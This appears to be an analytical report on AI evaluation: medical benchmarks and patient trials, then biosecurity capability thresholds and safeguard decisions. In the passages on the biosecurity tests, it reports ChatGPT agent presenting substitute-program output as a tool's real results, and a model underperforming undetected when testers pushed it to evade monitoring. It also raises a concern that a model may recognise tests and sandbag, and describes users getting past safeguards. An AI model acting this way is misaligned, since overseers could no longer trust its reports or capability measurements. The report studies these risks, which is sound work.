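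Some of that 37.7% seems to come from the answer options. When the researchers replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%. With images, the same change made the questions easier, and its score rose to 90.9%.

GPT-4o had the lowest score on these questions without images, 3.4%, because it usually declined to answer, which is what a patient would want a model to do. Adding "Unknown" as an answer option raised the other models' scores, apparently because it was easy to eliminate, and did not encourage them to abstain.

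In another test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option the right answer. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. A drop that large suggests that the model often relied on something other than the image, although they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read. They also found explanations that described features of an image the model had never received. A doctor who used such an explanation to check the answer would be misled.

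GPT-5 is now an old model, but the check is easy to run, and a hospital could ask any seller to repeat it. The result matters most for a product that reads scans, and a chatbot that only takes a patient's history doesn't need the check.

### How HealthBench works

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test models' replies to realistic questions rather than their exam answers. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop its 5,000 conversations. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that AI generated some of the conversations, that people trying to make models fail produced others, and that OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty.

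In HealthBench, the model has to write the best reply it can to the user's last message (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). Physicians wrote a separate rubric, or list of marking criteria, for each conversation, with 48,562 criteria in all and about ten per conversation. A reply earns up to 10 points for each good feature and loses up to 10 for each harmful one.

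In an invented example, a user writes that they have had a terrible headache since last night and that light hurts their eyes, and asks which painkiller to take.

| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advises emergency care if the headache began suddenly or the neck is stiff | +9 | Yes |
| Asks how quickly the headache began | +8 | No |
| Names a suitable painkiller and its daily limit | +4 | Yes |
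| Uses plain language | +3 | Yes |
| States that the headache is a migraine | −7 | Yes |

The reply earns 9 + 4 + 3 − 7 = 9 of a possible 24 points, or 37.5%. Without the unjustified diagnosis, it would have scored 67%. A different reply could score almost as much (62.5%) by asking about the onset, naming the painkiller and using plain language, without mentioning emergency care. The percentage alone doesn't show that this second reply might be much more dangerous for the user.

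Average scores also hide how bad a single reply can be, and a patient usually gets only one. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that scores on HealthBench dropped by a third in the worst case, and that models remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

The latest OpenAI figures come from the corrected GPT-6 Astra system card. HealthBench Professional covers clinicians' questions. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated.

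| Test (score adjusted for length) | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

OpenAI's adjustment for length subtracts 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional for each 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's replies averaged 3,185 characters, so it lost about 3.5 points. On the original HealthBench, its replies were shorter than 2,000 characters, and it gained 1.4 points.

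These adjustments make it risky to compare new scores with old ones. In 2025 OpenAI reported 67.2% on HealthBench for the reasoning version of GPT-5, well above GPT-6 Astra's adjusted score of 58.3%. The adjustment doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-6 Astra's unadjusted score is even lower, at 56.9%. Shorter replies and other changes to the test probably explain at least part of it, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's models have become worse at answering health questions.

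### When another model does the marking

OpenAI needed a cheap way to grade answers against nearly 50,000 criteria, so it used its own GPT-4.1. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other. That is a reasonable standard, but it leaves room for a lot of error if doctors often disagree.

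Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 10% of the criteria a reply meets and wrongly accepts 10% of those it doesn't. If all criteria count equally, a model that meets 60% of them scores 58%, and a perfect model scores only 90%. A benchmark stops being useful as models approach that limit. OpenAI thinks HealthBench is close to such a "noise ceiling" for leading models and recommends the Professional version instead.

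A grader that favours a particular style is worse, because it can change the ranking. If the grader in the example marked 20% of the unmet criteria as met when a reply sounded confident, a confident model would score 62% and an equally good but more cautious one would score 58%. That four-point difference is about as large as GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional. Developers who use their own models as graders should at least repeat the marking with a rival's model and with doctors.

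OpenAI has some evidence for the Professional version. In its internal testing, gains on that benchmark were much better at predicting gains on other, held-out tests. But if those tests also use model graders and rubrics, some of the agreement may come from the shared format, a problem Desai and colleagues found in other benchmarks.

Comparisons with doctors need similar care. Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, a page that collects published results, lists a score of 43.7 for replies written by physicians. The Decoder reports that unaided doctors scored lowest in OpenAI's early tests on HealthBench. In September 2024 doctors could improve the models' replies by editing them, but by April 2025 the newest models' replies beat the physicians'. These results probably partly reflect the quality of the models, but a busy doctor doesn't normally send a patient a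 long reply that covers ten criteria. In a consultation, the doctor could ask a question and wait for the answer.

### Records and everyday work

MedHELM, a collection of medical benchmarks from Stanford University, extends testing to other parts of a clinician's job, such as writing notes, communicating with patients and doing administrative work. Some of its tests use real clinical data. A hospital that wants help with discharge letters would learn more from a test of discharge letters than from a licensing exam. Alaa and colleagues point out that the choice of tasks and scoring still needs validation.

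Another approach is to let clinicians ask their own questions. Stanford HAI's *MedArena* checks that its users are clinicians, shows them replies from two randomly chosen models, and asks which they prefer. The questions are realistic, but a clinician's preference doesn't establish that a reply is accurate. Clinicians who ask because they don't know the answer may well prefer a wrong answer that is well written.

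Outside groups also combine tests into a single ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* currently puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points. A buyer could use such a ranking to choose which models to try, but would still have to test them on its own records, with the staff who would use them.

### The Oxford trial

All of the tests so far leave out the patient. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that included members of the public. Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, and his colleagues at the University of Oxford published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

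The researchers recruited 1,298 people to represent the UK adult population. Doctors had written ten scenarios, including a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who was constantly exhausted and breathless. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do, with options ranging from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they liked. Most people without a chatbot used a search engine, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

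The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports the models' results, and heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* adds the control group's.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% on average |
| People using a model | No more than 34.5% | No more than 44.2% |
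| Control group | 47% | About 43% |

People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were 12.5 points worse at identifying the condition. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, because the margin of error would be about 7.5 points even if each participant had judged only one scenario.

The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenario. In the chat logs, they named at least one in 65% to 73% of cases, a drop of 22 to 30 points, because they were working from what users told them. Users' own answers were at least another 30 points lower because users left out correct suggestions the models had made. Many replies mixed good and bad suggestions, and users had trouble telling them apart.

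Small differences in wording could greatly change the advice participants received. Science News describes two participants who were given the same scenario, a type of stroke in which blood floods the space around the brain. Both told GPT-4o they had a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One said they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o recommended getting help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room, advice that could have killed a real patient.

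The researchers also compared the participants' results with the models' scores on MedQA. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the model scored higher on the exam questions than the participants who used it scored in the study. Sometimes a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise online that it is somewhat misleading to say the models do much better "alone", because someone with expertise probably wrote the prompts. This is a fair point, and it applies equally to benchmarks, where an expert has already decided which facts to include. The trial measured what happens without an expert to make that choice.

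A better objection is that the participants weren't ill. Someone with a real headache knows when it started, can answer follow-up questions from experience and has more reason to pay attention, but may also be frightened or confused. The models date from late 2024, and better ones may handle vague descriptions better and give better advice about what to do. The tested models were weak at giving this advice even without users, so with perfect communication, participants would still have chosen the right action only about 56% of the time.

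### Later trials

One way to help users who don't know what to tell a chatbot is to have it ask them questions. Breda and colleagues at Google tested this with 13,917 Fitbit app users who had symptoms to discuss. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of SymptomAI, a chatbot that runs on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, while the other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

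The versions that asked questions were on average about 28% more accurate, counting a list as correct if the right diagnosis was among its first five suggestions. Versions that used the standard questions medical students learn did not differ significantly in accuracy from those that chose their own. This fits the Oxford finding that chatbots lose accuracy when users leave out details, and suggests that developers can recover some of that accuracy.

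The Google study doesn't contradict the rest of the Oxford result. Everyone in the Google study used AI, so the study can't show whether they would have done as well with a search engine. The researchers also scored the model's list of diagnoses rather than the user's conclusion, which matters because many of the Oxford participants failed to pick out a correct suggestion they had been shown.

SymptomAI also beat clinicians who read the same conversations. Judges ranked its list of diagnoses first in more than half of 517 cases, compared with a third expected by chance. But these clinicians couldn't question or examine the patients, as they normally would. The correct answers came from participants' own reports of what a doctor had told them, and only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants reported a diagnosis.

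*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), another study on Google's health app, compared two structured assistants with a plain chatbot for people preparing for an appointment. The trial was offered to 5,960 US adults. People who used the structured versions more often reported feeling prepared and confident about what to ask, and clinicians rated their conversations as more comprehensive and about equally safe. This is good evidence that design matters, but feeling prepared doesn't establish that people get better care.

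*Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises the most favourable result, which comes from a study by Cotte and colleagues. The study tracked both what patients intended to do and the care they received after using an AI symptom checker. Patients became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. Measuring the care patients received is an advantage over the Oxford trial. However, people often change their plans as symptoms get better or worse, so a change after using a tool is weaker evidence than a difference between randomised groups.

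Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that 98 patients at a Boston clinic talked to a diagnostic chatbot up to five days before their appointments, while doctors watched. Its suggestions matched the confirmed diagnosis in more than half of cases. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) adds that the doctors never had to stop a conversation under the safety rules they had set beforehand, but they corrected or added to up to six.

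None of the 98 patients' conversations needed a safety stop, but the true rate could still be about 3%. The study also had no comparison group, took place at one hospital and received its funding from Google's parent company. As a feasibility study, it justifies a larger trial. There is also little evidence on established triage tools. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found only four studies, all of systems that follow fixed rules.

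### What a narrow tool can show

The evidence for AI in breast screening is much better. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish randomised trial in *The Lancet*. The trial assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists without it. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference was not statistically significant.

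Cancers that appear between screenings matter because the detection rate can rise without any benefit to patients. Suppose ordinary screening finds 270 cancers and another 95 appear before the next appointment, so screening detects 74% of the total. If AI finds 80 more cancers that would never have caused harm, and the same 95 still appear later, the rate rises to 79%, but no woman is better off and 80 have had unnecessary treatment. If fewer cancers appeared between screenings, that would be a sign that AI had caught dangerous cancers earlier.

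Such a fall is hard to prove even in a huge trial because these cancers are rare. If there were 95 in one group and 84 in the other, the difference would be 11, with a margin of error of about 26. The Swedish result is therefore strong evidence that AI helps radiologists find more cancers. Its evidence that AI prevents missed cancers is encouraging but inconclusive.

A trial like this is feasible because the tool does one job. Every user is a professional, every input is a mammogram, and the alternative to using the tool is clear. A general chatbot is harder to test this way because users may ask it about a rash, then a drug interaction, and leave out their age. Its developer may also replace the model before a trial of that size has finished recruiting.

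### What regulators accept

In the United States, the EU and the UK, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. A company that sells a chatbot as a way to decide whether to go to hospital is selling a medical device. If the company offers the same model as a general assistant and states that it doesn't give medical advice, the model will usually fall outside medical device rules, even if many people ask it about chest pain. This gives developers an incentive to advertise medical benchmark scores while disclaiming medical use.

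OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* quotes its stated purpose as helping to "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". This is hard to distinguish from triage in practice, and no clinician reviews the advice before it reaches the patient.

US law exempts some software that advises clinicians from medical device regulation, if they can check the basis for its advice themselves. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients or interprets scans. Makers of most moderate-risk devices have to show that their product is about as safe and effective as one already on sale, which they can often do with past data, without a new trial. New kinds of device need more evidence, and the riskiest devices generally need clinical studies. If the FDA adopts the approach in its August discussion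 paper, benchmarks would become a formal first stage of testing for generative AI.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment above the lowest risk class, so an independent body has to assess it. Under EU guidance, the evidence should show that the software's output has a sound link to the patient's condition, that the software processes its input accurately and reliably, and that it gives clinically useful results in the intended patients. A benchmark mainly helps with the second of these. A HealthBench score could support a claim that a chatbot reliably gives replies doctors approve of, but the Oxford trial shows why the score can't replace results with users.

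The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, including many medical devices. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed those duties to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, and to December 2027 for other high-risk systems. Device makers still have to meet the medical device rules in the meantime.

The UK also classifies software by its intended purpose, and Great Britain accepts many devices that have already passed the EU's assessment. Since June 2025, British rules have required makers to monitor their products more closely after sale. This monitoring matters for chatbots because users may ask questions that nobody thought to test. heise online reports that a National Health Service strategy paper discusses chatbots as a "new gateway to the healthcare system".

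Benchmarks can still provide evidence for an application that would be hard to get from trials, such as how the invented chatbot handles rare emergencies. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, the company would need about 300 emergency cases with no misses. If 2% of users have an emergency, a trial would need about 15,000 people to find that many, whereas a benchmark can include all 300 from the start. The company should write those cases in the words of real patients, including the ones who only mention a "terrible headache".

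Evaluators can also use a benchmark to test whether a single detail changes a model's advice, by running the same case with and without it, which no trial could do with a real patient. Earlier studies found that models gave different advice when the case included the patient's race or sex, and less urgent advice when the patient mentioned that family or friends weren't worried.

Benchmarks can also help test updates. The FDA lets makers of AI devices agree with it in advance on which changes they may make and how they will test them, so they don't need a new application each time. If a trial has shown that one version of the chatbot helps patients, the company could use a benchmark to check that the next version isn't worse on the cases that mattered. This would work only if the benchmark covered whatever made the first version useful, such as asking when the headache began.

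## How developers turn results into safeguards and releases

Developers mostly decide for themselves how to handle the risk that a model might help someone make a weapon. They compare their test results with the capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks, then choose the safeguards and the release date. By contrast, a company has to satisfy a regulator before it can sell a chatbot as a medical device.

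### The thresholds and the tests behind them

Anthropic's lower threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it. Its higher threshold covers models that could replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need to develop novel weapons. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it could help novices create known threats. It reaches the Critical level if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without human help. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework covers models that could help people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale.

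All of these definitions concern help rather than information. Anthropic explains that a sufficiently advanced model might assist someone in real time when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong, which a website can't do.

None of the definitions includes a test score, so each developer has to choose tests and decide what the results mean. In June 2025 Epoch AI found that benchmarks made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. Google's early-warning tests are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic relies more on exercises with people, such as the trials in which biologists wrote laboratory procedures.

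OpenAI publishes numerical cut-offs, which it calls "indicative thresholds". Its card for GPT-6 Astra lists four tests for the High level. They all concern laboratory troubleshooting and hands-on knowledge, which OpenAI believes are among the main obstacles for a novice.

| Test for the High level | Cut-off | GPT-6 Astra | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
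| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get an upper limit on what the model can do. On the tacit knowledge test, this put Astra above the cut-off. The test has 60 questions, so the two scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Astra would have reached the cut-off by answering ten of those 16 questions correctly. It got 86% of the other questions right, so it could probably have done this unless the refused questions were much harder.

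Astra exceeded three of the four cut-offs, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. On the fourth test, ProtocolQA, it scored 41%, slightly below the 43% that OpenAI had reported for o3 with web access more than a year earlier. OpenAI later lowered the o3 figure after removing contaminated results. Astra's score is still puzzling because models improved greatly on other biology tests over that period. Strict grading or faulty questions may be holding down ProtocolQA scores.

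The tests for the Critical level measure biological design rather than troubleshooting. The model has to predict experimental results, and three of the four tests use unpublished data.

| What the model predicts | Cut-off | Best GPT-6 Astra score |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
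| How viruses interact with host cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra fell short of all four cut-offs, so OpenAI concluded that it wasn't Critical. A simple program scores 0.29 on the first test, so Astra covered about three-quarters of the distance from that score to the cut-off. OpenAI calls the cut-offs preliminary. It set them after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and also used an empirical baseline for the last test.

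These biology tests also stand in for chemistry, which OpenAI justifies by saying that biological threats could be more severe.

### Two decisions made without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its "AI Safety Level 3" protections for Claude Opus 4, including stronger filters to block help with weapons and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional". It could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the lower threshold, but had not established that it had.

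Epoch AI examined whether the tests justified that step. Anthropic had reported ten biology evaluations for Opus 4, compared with four in OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini, and had described each in more detail, though some of the detail was hard to interpret. One trial compared people who used a model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon with people who had only the internet. Anthropic said that a fivefold improvement over the internet-only group would mean significant additional risk. The internet-only group scored 25%, so if the maximum score was 100%, the largest possible improvement was fourfold and no model could have reached the cut-off. Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores, so readers couldn't tell whether the cut-off was reachable.

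Epoch AI also considered what sceptics say the tests leave out, particularly manual skill and access to a laboratory. It thought both objections had some merit but neither was decisive, because virologists don't seem to regard manual skill as much more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories.

Epoch AI concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that models could help amateurs make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was "largely justified" in adding the protections. These conclusions are compatible because models had beaten experts on the VCT, which Epoch AI considered much more informative than the other common benchmarks. That result removed one of the best reasons for thinking that a model couldn't help, although it didn't show that an amateur would succeed.

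Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but would treat the model as High anyway.

The benchmark results alone would probably not have prompted this. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting. It scored highest among the models on ProtocolQA but still below the median expert. On the tacit knowledge test, every model OpenAI tested beat the 80th-percentile expert, but none reached the score experts would have got by pooling their answers.

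Other evidence was mixed. The model answered four of SecureBio's ten questions that required extensive searching of the scientific literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. When it failed to run a biological design tool, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's results. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version that had no safeguards. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields. They also found errors that could set back someone with moderate experience by months, and said inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement.

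OpenAI's earlier models were already close to the High level, and its main argument was that several minor improvements could together bring a model to that level. Suppose a developer reconsiders its safeguards only when a model beats its predecessor by five points. If each release adds three points, the fifth will score 15 points higher than the original model without any of them having triggered a review. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline avoids this problem, but the developer still has to decide where the baseline should be.

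### GPT-6.2: High but not Critical

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller relative GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026 and rated both High in biology and chemistry. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card, describes slightly lower scores than before on the tests for the High level and a small overall improvement on the tests for the Critical level. SecureBio, an outside tester, also found no distinct leap in biological ability.

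OpenAI added several exploratory tests, including Bio-Probe, the forecasting test described earlier. Bio-Probe uses a small sample of 21 unpublished results from seven academics. If each result counted as one yes-or-no forecast, a model that got 15 right would score 71%, with a margin of error of about 19 points.

Another is EUREKA-Bench, in which the model invents new prediction methods. According to the card passages Turner quotes, OpenAI is interested in such creativity because it could open up dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate. A list of known dangerous tasks would not include them.

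The third test, by Sequitur Research, simulates several weeks of laboratory work. GPT-6.2 Astra had to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms and check the results. It designed the experiment, operated simulated instruments, handled samples and recovered from mistakes, with no human guidance after the run started. OpenAI says it does "not yet have an indicative threshold" for what would be concerning.

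This gap matters because completing the engineering process without human help is one of the two ways a model can reach the Critical level. The four prediction tests for GPT-6 Astra covered only biological design. The laboratory simulation is closer to the other way of reaching Critical, but no score on it counts as a warning yet. Even with a cut-off, the results would need careful interpretation, because GPT-5.5 did far worse with real equipment than in simulation in the automated chemistry experiments described earlier.

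OpenAI also asked two experts in pandemic science to try to get dangerous ideas out of a version of the model without safeguards. They found that it struggled to combine known biology into creative or novel threats. This is reassuring about the situation they tested, in which someone without specialist knowledge asks brief, open-ended questions. But the Critical level is about help for experts, who could write much better prompts and recognise a promising idea in a poor answer.

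Mowshowitz doubts that GPT-6.2 Astra deserves a Critical rating in biology, but he isn't confident of this. One of his concerns is that the model may recognise tests and deliberately underperform. OpenAI reports that it showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. In GPT-6 Astra's card, OpenAI also reported that the earlier model could underperform without being caught when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Nobody has shown that either model deliberately underperformed on the biology tests.

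### After models overtook the experts

A low score used to be enough for a developer to release a model without extra protections. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, fell below even the company's most conservative thresholds for biological risk, according to Epoch AI. By 2026, OpenAI treated all three models in its GPT-5.6 family as High in biology and chemistry and adapted safeguards to each.

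Once a developer accepts that its models are above a threshold, the tests for that threshold rarely affect its decisions. OpenAI would have rated GPT-6.2 Astra High whether its scores had risen or fallen slightly. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four tests for the High level because models may have saturated them. If it does so without replacing them, a model like GPT-6 Astra would be above the cut-off on one remaining test and below it on the other.

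Developers now have to work out whether a model has reached the next threshold and whether the existing safeguards are strong enough. OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), and it changed which high-risk requests the models refuse. It had trained GPT-6 Astra to be more cautious with users whom its systems flag as potentially high risk. OpenAI also lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for its life-sciences model. A developer can therefore release the same model to different people on different terms, rather than releasing it to everyone or withholding it.

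Better safeguards can also make capability tests harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra refused more questions than earlier models on some tests for the High level. Because OpenAI counts refusals as correct, the model's adjusted scores jumped. The company attributes most of that jump to safety training rather than greater ability. For the Critical level, OpenAI reports results from a version it trained not to refuse.

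Anthropic has made similar decisions. Its conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1, described earlier, concerned the higher threshold, not the lower one. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google's early-warning level for these weapons, and Google added protections as a precaution before deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold itself.

Reaching the highest capability level doesn't necessarily stop a release. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity for a new model. It then rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in that area and released it in September, with encrypted copies of the model, wider monitoring and stricter controls on use inside the company. If a future model reached the Critical level in biology, the release decision might also be about which safeguards would be sufficient.

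### Developers marking their own work

One objection to this system is that developers choose their own tests, so a company can avoid failing a test by not running it. Epoch AI points out that nobody knew how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's weapon-acquisition trial, although the two companies' models were about equally capable overall. Four of the eight developers it examined (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published no biology evaluations that it could find by June 2025. xAI has since published some.

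Developers can also change the cut-offs, and OpenAI's cards show how much the choice of expert score matters. For three of the four High tests, OpenAI now uses the score of the 80th-percentile expert. For the tacit knowledge test, it uses 80%, the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. The 80th-percentile expert scored 63% on that test, so using the same standard as for the other tests would have put every model in the 2025 comparison above the cut-off.

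OpenAI has also described the ProtocolQA figure of 54% in two ways, as the experts' "consensus" score in 2025 and as the 80th-percentile expert's score in 2026. Both descriptions may be correct, but readers need to know how OpenAI calculated the figure to judge whether it is a demanding standard.

A developer may change a test for reasons other than avoiding a bad result. OpenAI has retired two of its earlier tests for the Critical level and explained why. In one, the model had to identify which proteins would bind to a target. Some versions worked out from the name of a setting in the test software that each question had only one correct answer. In the other, OpenAI scored DNA designs using another program's predictions, so a model could do well by copying that program's mistakes. OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's results on both tests a final time. The model scored far below both the old and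 new cut-offs, so the change didn't affect its rating.

A developer may benefit from either a low or a high score. Low scores make a release cheaper, and Epoch AI warns that this gives companies a reason to test or report too little. A high score can be useful publicity. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra's Critical cybersecurity rating in the same overview that called it the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. A company that can afford strong safeguards might also welcome rules that its smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

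A company could gain from announcing a real danger, so these incentives don't show which ratings are wrong. But because of them, outsiders should give more weight to results that would have been hard for the developer to ignore, such as a score above a cut-off it published before running the test. Sequitur's simulation can't provide that kind of evidence until OpenAI sets a cut-off. OpenAI can reasonably try out a new test before deciding what score would be worrying, but it should publish the cut-off before it tests the next model.

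### Precaution without proof of harm

Developers can reply that they don't need proof that a model is dangerous before adding safeguards. Under the rule described earlier, a company that thinks its model is probably harmless may still have good reason to add them if wrongly ruling out danger would do much more harm than a false alarm. This is the best defence of the decisions on Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent. The later Active Site trial doesn't show that either company was wrong, because it couldn't rule out a moderate effect.

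The argument for precautionary safeguards is weaker if no evidence could lead a developer to relax them. OpenAI writes that laboratory uplift studies might eventually change its conclusion about the High level. To make that a real possibility, it could say in advance what result would be enough. Suppose it promised to relax its filters if a trial showed that AI adds less than two percentage points to novices' success rate. If about 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, as in the Active Site trial, and AI has no effect, the trial would need nearly 1,200 people per group to get a margin of error that small. The Active Site trial had fewer than 80 per group. Precautionary safeguards are therefore likely to stay in place for years.

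That is acceptable if they rarely interrupt ordinary biology. Broad filters that stop researchers from working on infectious diseases need a better justification, because they may also slow the development of vaccines and treatments.

A developer should want stronger evidence before ruling out the Critical level than before ruling out High, because a new kind of biological threat could do far more damage than a known one. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High because it couldn't exclude that level, but concluded that GPT-6 Astra was below Critical because the model missed four preliminary cut-offs. In the earlier example, where a wrong rule-out was 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, even a 1% chance of danger was enough to justify safeguards. Four related prediction tests, with cut-offs that OpenAI itself finds difficult to set, probably can't establish that the chance is below 1%.

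OpenAI could fairly answer that safeguards for the Critical level are much more burdensome, which raises the probability needed to justify them. But the company has already strengthened its protections because of GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity rating. Mowshowitz says he would be more worried about the biology rating if the models were not already Critical in cybersecurity. Where measures such as secure storage and wider monitoring protect against both risks, adding them for biology creates little extra burden.

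### What real use can show

After release, a developer can monitor how people use a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including biology. McPhillips's news article *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes five biology cases in which users got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research.

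In one case, a scientist wanted help writing a grant application for research that would alter a virus. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that such research could lead to better vaccines but could also make the virus more dangerous. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Anthropic banned the accounts but didn't name the researchers or their institutions, partly because it was unsure of their aims.

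These cases provide information that no benchmark can. Some of the people involved were working scientists, while the lower thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI focus on people with little training. A test of dangerous knowledge is also unlikely to cover grant applications, though funding can matter as much to a research project as a correct procedure. If similar requests keep appearing, evaluators will have a reason to test how much models help trained teams plan and organise their work.

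Anthropic also found one case in which researchers used an outside platform that automatically sent rejected prompts to another AI model, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. A safeguard evaluation would count Claude's refusal as a success, even if the researchers got their answer seconds later from another company's model. How much a refusal reduces the danger therefore depends partly on what other available models can do and whether they also refuse.

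The five cases don't prove that Claude has helped anyone make a weapon, and they don't show how common such attempts are. Anthropic selected notable cases, and it can't count the users it failed to detect. It also says that people exploit the overlap between beneficial and harmful biology to maintain "plausible deniability", which makes even the cases it found hard to classify.

None of the cases in the report involved Anthropic's more powerful Fable or Mythos models, according to WDBO. The stronger safeguards on those models may have deterred misuse, or the users may have lacked access to them or hidden their purpose more successfully. Anthropic could learn more by having testers pose as such users, with harmless projects and false explanations, and counting how many its monitoring catches. If it caught 18 out of 20, the true detection rate for that kind of disguise would probably be between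 about 70% and 97%.

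## Outside testing, reporting standards and legal duties

Anthropic decided which misuse cases to publish, and OpenAI set the cut-offs used to help judge whether its own models count as dangerous. Outsiders can check some of this work, but only if the developer lets them test the model or publishes enough detail for them to follow what it did, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

### Three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra

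SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, which found the flaw in a backup safeguard, took less than three weeks from first access to final report.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first access |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access | 0 |
| 30 October | SecureBio sends preliminary findings | 4 |
| 6 November | OpenAI sends updated versions, close to the ones it plans to launch | 11 |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report | 18 |
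| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model | 22 |
| 2 December | SecureBio publishes a summary | 37 |

OpenAI trains the model to refuse hazardous requests and uses separate filters to block conversations that involve dangerous biology. SecureBio received several versions of the same underlying model with different combinations of these safeguards, including one with neither. It ran question sets, agentic tasks and the refusal benchmark BioTIER, and its virologists also questioned the model by hand.

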